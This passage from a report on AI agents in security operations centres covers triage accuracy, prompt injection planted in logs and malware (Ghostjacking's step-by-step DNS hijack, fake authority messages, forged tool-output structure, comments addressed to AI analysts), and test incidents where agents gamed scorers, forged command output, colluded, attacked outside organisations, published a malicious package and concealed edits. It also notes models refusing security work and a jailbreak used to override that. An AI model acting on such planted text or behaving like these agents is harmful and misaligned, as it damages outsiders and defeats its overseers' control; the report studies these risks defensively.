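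The debate between the roles probably did little to reduce missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the 1,247 proposals. Each was a false alarm that it correctly closed, so it never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50, the same number as the whole system.

Much of the improvement may come from the Strategist's instructions. They say that wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one, and they tell the model to try other searches when the first ones return little. They also say that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself, so finding nothing else doesn't mean the scan is harmless. This is good advice, but it fits this test very closely, because Tsegai and colleagues had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recordings.

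The attacks in the sample were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless alerts. Two Wazuh rules for web-server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The filter would do badly on most company websites, where broken links and harmless software cause the same errors. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other sources.

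In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 178 labelled alerts. Several caught most of the real ones, but a linear classifier, a much older and cheaper statistical method, had the best overall score. This is another reason to include a simple baseline in any comparison. However, a linear classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, which many companies lack.

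A second test of AIDA used the same instructions on another set of recordings with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. With only 20 attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Results still depended heavily on the model. With AIDA, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights, caught 50 of the attacks in the 54-attack sample, while Llama 3.1 8B caught five.

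### The same model in a different workflow

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a study from Oslo, shows more directly how much a model's verdict depends on the steps around it. The researchers invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server. One set covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other a quiet period. Four models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, judged each case 100 times.

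With only the alert and a short summary of network events, no model classified the attack as malicious in any of the 400 runs. Eilertsen and colleagues then had each model follow a fixed sequence of steps. The model picked from a menu of prepared database queries and chose keywords for a compulsory search of the text logs. Ordinary code ran the searches, a second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or requested one more round. With this process, the models classified the attack as malicious in 370 runs, or about 93%.

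The jump from 0% to 93% overstates the fall in misses, because many of the original verdicts were "uncertain", and a SOC would normally pass those cases to a person. The number of attacks that a model called benign fell from 136 to 7 out of 400. That is still a large improvement, although 100 of the original 136 came from one model, Gemma 3, which called everything benign. GPT-5-mini missed no attacks in the new workflow, but it also called every harmless case uncertain, so it would not have closed any alerts.

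All 400 runs used the same attack, and the instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for, so the study measures how reliably the workflow finds one known pattern. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a similar effect in attack investigations, where a structured workflow succeeded 85.1% of the time with its weakest model, while an ordinary SOC workflow reached 61.1% with its best.

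### Selected evidence and raw logs

Models do much better when someone else has already found the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABench, a set of tests that includes 135 network alerts. For each alert, the model received a recording of network traffic, cut to about 10,000 packets, and had to decide whether the alert was real. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1 attack and raised 7 false alarms.

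Those miss rates, 5.5% and 1.8%, are far below the ones in ALERT-BENCH, partly because the models are newer. They also did not have to choose which machine, log or hour to examine, so they could not miss an attack by searching in the wrong place.

SIABench also contains 25 longer investigations with a total of 229 questions, on which the same models were less reliable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average case but got everything right in only eight of the 25 cases, and GPT-5 did so in five. Early errors carried forward. A model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer any of the later questions about it. Weaker models often stopped at the obvious clue. For example, they named the address that sent the most packets as the source of a scan without checking for the pattern that scans leave.

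*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives a model a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records and requires it to report the exact time of every malicious event. The model gets no alert or guiding questions, and it can make at most 50 queries per hunt, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run found them all. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every type of attacker goal, such as stealing credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 types, and the other four models reached it on none.

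This result does not mean that the model would miss 96% of intrusions, because one attack can produce hundreds of malicious log events and a SOC may need to find only one of them to start an investigation. The test also measures threat hunting, which starts without an alert, so its score is not comparable with a triage verdict. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives the same model an average of 46%, evidently on a different measure. The benchmark comes from Simbian, which has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough, since it sells AI for security work and reports 95% accuracy in customers' systems with the help of its own techniques.

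Even so, a test from Alibaba also suggests that the difficulty is real. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised computers, along with the alerts a security product had raised. The models were generally good at explaining what the alerts pointed to but often missed parts of the intrusion that had set off no alert. On average, they scored 75.4% for identifying the intrusion and 58.8% for finding what the attacker had installed to keep access. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 72.4%, which also covers its plan for repairing the damage. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

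### Scores for newer models

The most recent models with published scores on SOC work date from July 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company, taken from a public contest run by Splunk, a SIEM supplier. The models could search the original logs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, two versions of GPT-5.6 earned 92.1% and 91.4%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

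The contest dates from 2017, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked them the same questions without logs or tools. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0%, so its full score partly reflects what it already knew or could guess. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6%, which makes its full score of 88.4% better evidence of investigative skill.

Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher with about 600 tool calls than DeepSeek did with about 4,500, and Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the right searches. Their findings fit those from ALERT-BENCH, where extra searching often produced more empty results.

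Newer models are clearly much better at working through logs than GPT-4.1, and they would probably miss fewer of the ALERT-BENCH attacks. But we can't work out how many fewer from the contest scores. Every question in the contest assumes that an attack took place, so a model never has the chance to dismiss one. For most questions, it also receives the answers to earlier questions.

Some models also refuse security work because it resembles hacking. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 runs. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules) to make GPT-5 complete all their cases. If a model refuses to handle an alert in a live SOC, the policy layer should send the alert to a person.

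### 10,000 alerts a day

The practical effect of a 3% miss rate depends on how many alerts there are and how few of them come from attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from attacks. Its AI agent misses 3% of the attack alerts and raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. On average, the agent escalates 9.7 attack alerts and 999 harmless ones each day, about 1,009 in total. It dismisses 0.3 attack alerts a day, or about 110 a year.

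| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Escalations a day | Share that are attacks | Attack alerts missed a year | Chance that a closed alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 1,009 | 1 in 104 | 110 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 3% | 1.2% | 130 | 1 in 13 | 110 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 1,005 | 1 in 168 | 1,460 | 1 in 2,200 |

The false-alarm rate determines most of the workload. If each escalation takes an analyst ten minutes, 1,009 escalations fill 21 eight-hour shifts. At AIDA's ALERT-BENCH rate of 1.2%, escalations would fill fewer than three. A team overloaded with 1,009 escalations may also overlook the one in 104 that is a real attack.

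In the earlier cost example, closing an alert was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was below about 1 in 10,000. The last column shows that, on average, the agent that misses 3% of attacks comfortably meets that threshold, while the one that misses 40% does not.

Suppliers sometimes advertise the share of closed alerts that were harmless, but this figure barely differs between these two agents. It is 99.997% for the agent that misses 3% of attacks and 99.96% for the one that misses 40%. Checking a few closed alerts at random doesn't reveal much either. At the lower miss rate, someone who reviewed 100 random closed alerts a day would find a missed attack about once every 300 days.

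### Missed alerts and missed intrusions

Missing an alert doesn't always mean missing the intrusion, because one intruder often sets off many alerts. All 225 attack alerts in the main ALERT-BENCH test came from the same campaign, and even the worst method escalated 67 of them. An analyst who looked into any of those might have uncovered the rest.

The same model tends to make the same mistake on similar alerts, so repeated alerts give less protection than they would if errors were independent. With independent errors, an agent that missed 40% of attack alerts would miss all five alerts from an intruder only about 1% of the time. AIDA missed all three alerts from the search for network services. With independent errors and a 3.1% miss rate, that would happen about once in 30,000 tries. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five common methods missed, 20 came from the WordPress scan.

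The harm from dismissing an alert also depends on how soon the agent escalates a later one from the same attack. If it dismisses a scan on Monday but escalates a suspicious administrator login on Tuesday, the company may lose nothing. If it escalates nothing until a large upload of customer data, the intruder may already have the data. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may set off only one alert, and if the agent dismisses that one, it misses the intrusion.

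Scans are also a poor guide to how much harm a miss does, since many never lead to a break-in. A system could catch hundreds of scan alerts and still dismiss the single alert that shows the attacker getting in. To measure its exposure, a company therefore needs to count intrusions as well as alerts, and to record how far each intrusion had progressed before the agent first escalated it.

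## Can attackers mislead the AI through the evidence it reads?

In the tests so far, the models made mistakes without anyone trying to mislead them. Attackers can also cause mistakes, because they write much of what a SOC's AI reads. Researchers who planted text in logs have got models to call attacks harmless, leave them out of summaries and run an attacker's commands.

### Evidence that attackers write

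When a browser requests a web page, it sends the page's address and a line naming its own software, called the user agent. The server usually logs both, and the sender can put any text in either. Attackers can also choose the text in domain names that a computer looks up, email headers and the username in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that this makes logs easier to exploit than web pages or documents. Someone who hides instructions on a web page depends on an AI opening it, whereas a SOC collects suspicious traffic on purpose. The attacker needs no account at the company, and one request can carry both a break-in attempt and the text meant to hide it.

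Deleting these fields would keep planted text away from the model, but it would also remove the evidence the model needs to judge the alert. The web address may contain the database command that the attacker tried to run, and the user agent may identify the attacker's scanning tool.

Log systems shorten and reformat what they receive, so some planted text is lost before the AI reads it. *Poisoning the SOC*, a study by Seymour at Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive into a working SIEM and tested which ones influence the agents that read them. According to Seymour, an attacker might use planted text to hide an attack, send the agent after a decoy, stop it from reaching any conclusion, or direct its tool calls.

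### From a blocked request to a hijacked domain

In August 2026 Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, showed a complete attack of this kind at the hacking conference DEF CON. It called the technique Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describe the version that used Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites:

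1. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, with a message in the user agent field.
2. The firewall blocks the request and logs the message word for word.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent retrieves the log entry, which puts the attacker's message into the model's context, the text from which it works.
4. The message looks like a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records, which direct visitors and email to the right servers. The model treats the finding as real.
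5. The agent has permission to change those records, so it "fixes" the problem by pointing the domain to the attacker's server. It then reports the issue as resolved.

Everything worked as intended except the model's judgement in the fourth step. An agent that could not change records could only have given the analyst a false report, although that might still have hidden an attack.

### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

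Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types part of a command, the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

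David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection. David C explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. The company's instructions, the analyst's question and the attacker's log entry arrive in the same sequence, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. A label such as "untrusted data" only adds more text that affects the prediction.

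David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy that is "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the attack less likely and limit the damage. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a model.

This argument shows why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, but it doesn't show how often a model will follow it. Human analysts also read their instructions and the evidence in the same language, and they seldom follow instructions they find in a log entry. David C also hedges, writing that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) finds the SQL comparison outdated for another reason. Prompt injection began as a way to manipulate a single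 input, but attacks now run through several steps, much like malware.

### What planted text looks like

The crudest method is for attackers to plant text in the evidence that directly commands the AI to ignore earlier instructions and call the activity harmless. Developers have known about this wording for years, and it now often fails.

A false explanation gives the model a reason instead of an order. For example, planted text may describe the attacker's traffic as part of an approved security test, or present a harmful command as the standard fix for an error. This is harder to reject than an order because genuine logs contain similar statements, and an approved test is a good reason to close an alert. The model can't tell from the log entry alone whether the statement is true. It would need to check a record that the attacker can't edit, such as the company's list of scheduled tests.

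Forged structure imitates the formatting a model uses to identify where each piece of text came from. An attacker might add a fake end to the log entry, followed by a made-up verdict, or a sender label that makes the text look like a message from the SOC's administrator. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima used both methods against agents that investigate compromised computers. Nakajima created a scheduled task on a Windows machine and put the forged text in its settings, starting with the brackets that normally close a tool's output. Some agents then reported finding no threat. In another version, the agent reported a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as malicious, which could waste an investigator's time.

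### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Attackers also put text in malicious files to mislead the AI models that examine them. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reviews 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's threat researchers collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its code begins with a comment, addressed to any AI reading the file, claiming that the program only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The comment has no effect when the program runs. Over the next 15 months, it appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

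An early sample that Check Point Research (2025) found used a single direct instruction. Later examples are more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals browser data and saved passwords. The researchers link the program to North Korea with high confidence. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired logins, full disks and repeated failures, in formatting that imitates the prompt of an AI triage tool. The messages seem meant to make the model give up on the file, which might suit the attacker almost as well as having the model judge it harmless.

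ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports a simpler way to stop an analysis. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that included a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment was meant to trigger a refusal from the model's safety training, which might stop the model from reading as far as the malicious code. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the harmful part.

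Real attackers almost certainly use these techniques, but it is much less clear how well they work. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether Gaslight's messages misled any model, and ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt. In Cisco's tests, the best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of runs. That is too unreliable for an attacker to depend on, but a comment takes almost no effort to add. A SOC that already sends refusals to a person can remove much of the attacker's benefit by sending unfinished analyses to a person too.

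### Wrong verdicts in *Poisoning the Watchtower*

Pandey and Bhujang measured how planted text changes a model's judgement of logs. They generated artificial records of attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection, and planted text in one attacker-controlled field of each. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then did three tasks: classify the event, summarise it and recommend a response. Each combination of task, defence and type of planted text covered 120 attacks.

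Direct commands never made the model classify an attack as benign, but fake messages from SOC staff did for 68% of the attacks when the model had no defence. Forged structure worked best against summaries, succeeding 96% of the time. In one case the model described an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine application traffic.

| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, constrained output | Forged structure, no defence | Forged structure, constrained output |
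|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise the event | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

In the constrained condition, the prompt also marked the log fields as untrusted, and the model could give only one of a few fixed answers. Together, these changes reduced the attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, averaged over all tasks and attack types. Both averages are low partly because half of the attack types hardly ever worked. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

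The failed direct commands also serve as a control. The model called none of those 120 attacks benign, so it could recognise them, and the fake messages very likely caused the 68%.

Summaries deserve more attention than they usually get. A summary can omit a break-in without containing a false sentence, so the analyst who reads it has no reason to open the original log. A wrong label is easier to catch because it appears in a field that someone can count and audit.

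We can infer little from these rates about the best current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o mini. The logs were also artificial, and the model couldn't search for further evidence. Pandey and Bhujang give another reason to distrust old rates in general. Their simple simulator, built from earlier published results, predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model.

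### Attacker commands in LogJack

An attacker can gain more by misleading an agent that can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. These agents read much the same kind of logs as a SOC agent. Shah wrote 32 log entries, each containing a harmful command, such as one that gives an account extra access or downloads and runs a program. Many presented the command as the fix for a realistic error, with a made-up procedure number. Shah tested each model on each entry five times. The test software intercepted every harmful command before it could run.

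The first column below shows how often a model tried to run the attacker's exact command when its instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems. The second shows the same rate with an added instruction not to carry out fixes. The last two show how often the model tried to run any dangerous command, first on the attack entries and then on ten harmless ones, again with permission to fix problems.

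| Model | Attacker's exact command | Same, told not to fix | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
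| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's exact command, but it ran a different dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. It never did this on harmless logs, so the planted text probably did affect it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials, about as often as on harmless logs, so that rate alone doesn't show that the attacker influenced it. However, in 14 of the 25 attack trials where it ran a dangerous command, it ran the attacker's exact command. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials, which would make it a poor choice for this work even if nobody were attacking.

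Models sometimes helped with an attack even after detecting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified an entry as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system.

Adding one sentence that told the model not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to under 2% for every model except Llama. That is a large effect for such a small change, but the instruction also rules out the automatic repairs that some companies want from an agent. It doesn't prevent wrong verdicts either, since a model can still report what the attacker wants without running anything.

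### Ghostjacking and the same model

Tenet's attack on Cloudflare succeeded nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. SC Media reports that the agent was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that had scored 0% in LogJack four months earlier.

Part of the gap may come from what the two tests counted. LogJack's 0% counts only exact copies of the attacker's command. In the Cloudflare attack, the planted text described a false problem and the agent made a change to resolve it. LogJack might have recorded a similar response among the 19.4% of trials with some other dangerous command. Tenet also refined one attack against one set-up, while Shah wrote a varied collection without adapting it to any model. The two results are compatible, and they show that a model can resist most planted texts and still be misled by a single good one.

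Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be from about 55% to almost 100%. The demonstration shows that this attack could work repeatedly against a capable 2026 model with permission to change DNS records, but not how often such attacks would succeed across companies.

Tenet also has a product to sell, and press reports made the exposure sound wider than Tenet's evidence shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This seems to be based on the 42% that use Cloudflare and the 48% that use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also exploited, but a company can use either without connecting an agent to it. Tenet identified 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare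 set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from Tenet's earlier work on coding agents. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), agents at more than 100 organisations ran harmless test code that Tenet had planted in fake bug reports. We can't calculate a success rate because we don't know how many agents read the reports and ignored them. But the companies had set up these agents themselves, so the weakness isn't limited to test environments.

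### Marking, training and filtering

Developers can try to stop planted text inside the model or just before it reaches the model. The simplest option is marking, where the company's software wraps each log field in tags and the instructions tell the model to treat anything inside them as data. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, marking reduced the success rate of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%. It helped much less against forged structure, which still succeeded in 75% of summaries, down from 96%, probably because an attacker can imitate a closing tag. Ordinary code can at least convert any tags in the attacker's text into harmless characters before the model reads them.

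Developers can also train a model to give its real instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. Direct commands failed in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which is consistent with such training. LogJack also suggests that newer models resist better. The three oldest models it tested, from 2024 and the first half of 2025, ran the attacker's exact command in 52.5% to 86.2% of trials. The other five, released between December 2025 and February 2026, did so in 0% to 33.1%. The models come from different companies and differ in size, so age may not fully explain the gap. Still, the best current models are probably harder to mislead than GPT-4o, though LogJack's averages don't show whether they would resist an attack like Tenet's.

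A filter checks text before it reaches the model. Shah ran the 32 attack entries through three filters, one from Microsoft, one from Google and one open-source. The Microsoft and open-source filters each caught one entry, and Google's caught none. All three detected the same planted text when Shah removed the surrounding log format, apparently because the timestamps and error messages had made it look like normal operations. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the message. After Tenet told Sentry that its service had carried Tenet's fake bug reports, Sentry blocked the specific text used in them.

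Fetterman is more optimistic about detection in malware, arguing that text meant for a model must be in plain language and is therefore always detectable. The argument holds for a comment that attackers copy word for word, as they did with the one in FRUITSHELL. It's less convincing for new wording, or for a false explanation in a log, where similar plain language is normal. But a message to an AI analyst has no innocent purpose inside a program, so if a scanner recognises one, that is strong evidence that the file is malicious.

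### Does a fixed answer format help?

Nakajima found that the wording of the analyst's prompt strongly affected whether the attack succeeded. Four models examined a machine containing text planted to mislead them, 50 times for each of four prompts. With the most formal prompt, which required an answer in a fixed data format, the attack succeeded in 12% of runs against one model and never against the other three. With less formal prompts, it succeeded in up to 100% of runs against Qwen3-235B and up to 34% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

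Pandey and Bhujang got a different result. When they added a fixed set of answers to marked fields, false authority succeeded 33% of the time in classification, up from 15%.

The planted text probably explains much of this. Nakajima planted an instruction to reply with a particular sentence, which doesn't fit the required format. Pandey and Bhujang used fake messages to ask for a label, and "benign" was one of the permitted answers. A fixed format can stop a model from adding text that the attacker dictated, but not from choosing the wrong answer. Nakajima's formal prompt also set out the steps of the investigation and listed warning signs, which may have helped as much as the format.

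### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use planted text that someone wrote once and never improved. Real attackers can see what fails and try something else. Shah cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues, who designed attacks around each of eight defences and got past all of them. Results against fixed text should therefore be treated as a best-case estimate of how well a defence works.

Tenet showed that an attacker can automate this work. In a separate laboratory test, one AI agent wrote attacks and another received them. The two agents' sessions shared no memory. According to Tenet, each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until the attack worked.

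An attacker with a low success rate may still succeed by trying repeatedly. In LogJack, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 8.8% of the time. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success. Repeating the same text would help less, because a model may respond to it the same way each time. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one obvious entry in all five trials and followed one disguised entry in all five.

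Repeated attempts also expose the attacker. David C recommends logging enough of a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice someone refining an attack. The models can help, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected planted text in 72% of its LogJack trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 80%. If the SOC's software turned each detection into an alert, an attacker experimenting on the live system would probably be caught early. An attacker with access to the same model can avoid this by experimenting elsewhere and sending the company only the version that works.

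## When do AI agents exceed their authority without any attacker?

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody tries to mislead it. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each learned that agents in their security tests had attacked real people or organisations outside the tests. The tasks involved hacking, but nobody had asked the agents to hack outsiders.

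Four causes recur in these cases, and each could arise in a SOC. An agent may misread its instructions and isolate a server whose name resembles the one in the ticket. It may pursue a legitimate goal by forbidden means, such as closing alerts unread to clear the backlog. It may mistake a live network for a training exercise. It may also have wider permissions than its task requires, which makes any of these failures more harmful.

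### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each of OpenAI's agents worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had to break into a practice program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

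On 8 July, one agent concluded that its exercise had no legitimate solution. It set up a message board on an internal OpenAI service, and more than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours. They soon had a general method for producing valid flags without solving the exercises. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

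The agents then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would reject a flag that had obviously come from cheating. They spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate, which required knowing how the scorer worked. Learning this was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their authority covered the practice programs, but not coordinating with each other, leaving the sandbox or entering another company's systems.

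Agents also forged the recorded output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts. The forgeries the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These figures cover only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agents had therefore broken into OpenAI's systems as well as an outsider's. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings explain the agents' conduct but not why OpenAI failed to stop it sooner.

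### Claude in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth. A further search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

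In all four incidents, the task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The prompt also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 mostly misread its instructions. In four runs, it failed against its fictional target and then found a real company with a nearly identical name. Its reasoning identified the company's website as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded user records, read private chats and deleted a user's account.

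Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, so it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When outside machines installed the package, the model took them for actors in the exercise. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

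An unreleased research model also decided that it was in a replica of the internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then realised that the company was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism because the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

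In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a second configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access and changed the settings.

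### AISI's test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that they needed it to download tools while working on simulated networks. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

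In the worst run, the agent had excessive permissions and also took a forbidden route. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

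AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misconduct, because some agents behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes many runs in which the model may never have reached the internet or had any reason to try. Models therefore rarely exceeded their authority across Anthropic's testing as a whole, but one model did so often when it had a very hard task and open access.

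### Who noticed

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI saw odd activity on its own side; the activity lasted at least a week | Agents entered live systems and took data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in its July review | Agents reached several hundred database records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found the run in its July review | 15 outside machines ran the package, and the model entered a company's database |
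| Research model | Anthropic, in its July review | The model entered one company's application |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic in August, seven months later | The model changed a third party's settings and read one person's data |
| AISI's agents | AISI's security team, about three days after the activity began | AISI found none |

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. The affected organisations had not noticed anything. AISI was much quicker, stopping every run within an hour of an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But the alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the test. Nobody was reading the transcripts at the time either, though they contained plenty of evidence, as an agent's trace often does.

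AISI's good outcome also depended on people outside AISI. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to ending badly.

There are probably other cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

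### Misaligned models or badly configured tests?

Some observers blame the test environments. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for Sophos the day after Anthropic's July disclosure, describes a containment failure that established security practice could have prevented. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise stresses that no model had decided to break out. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as its developers and users intend.

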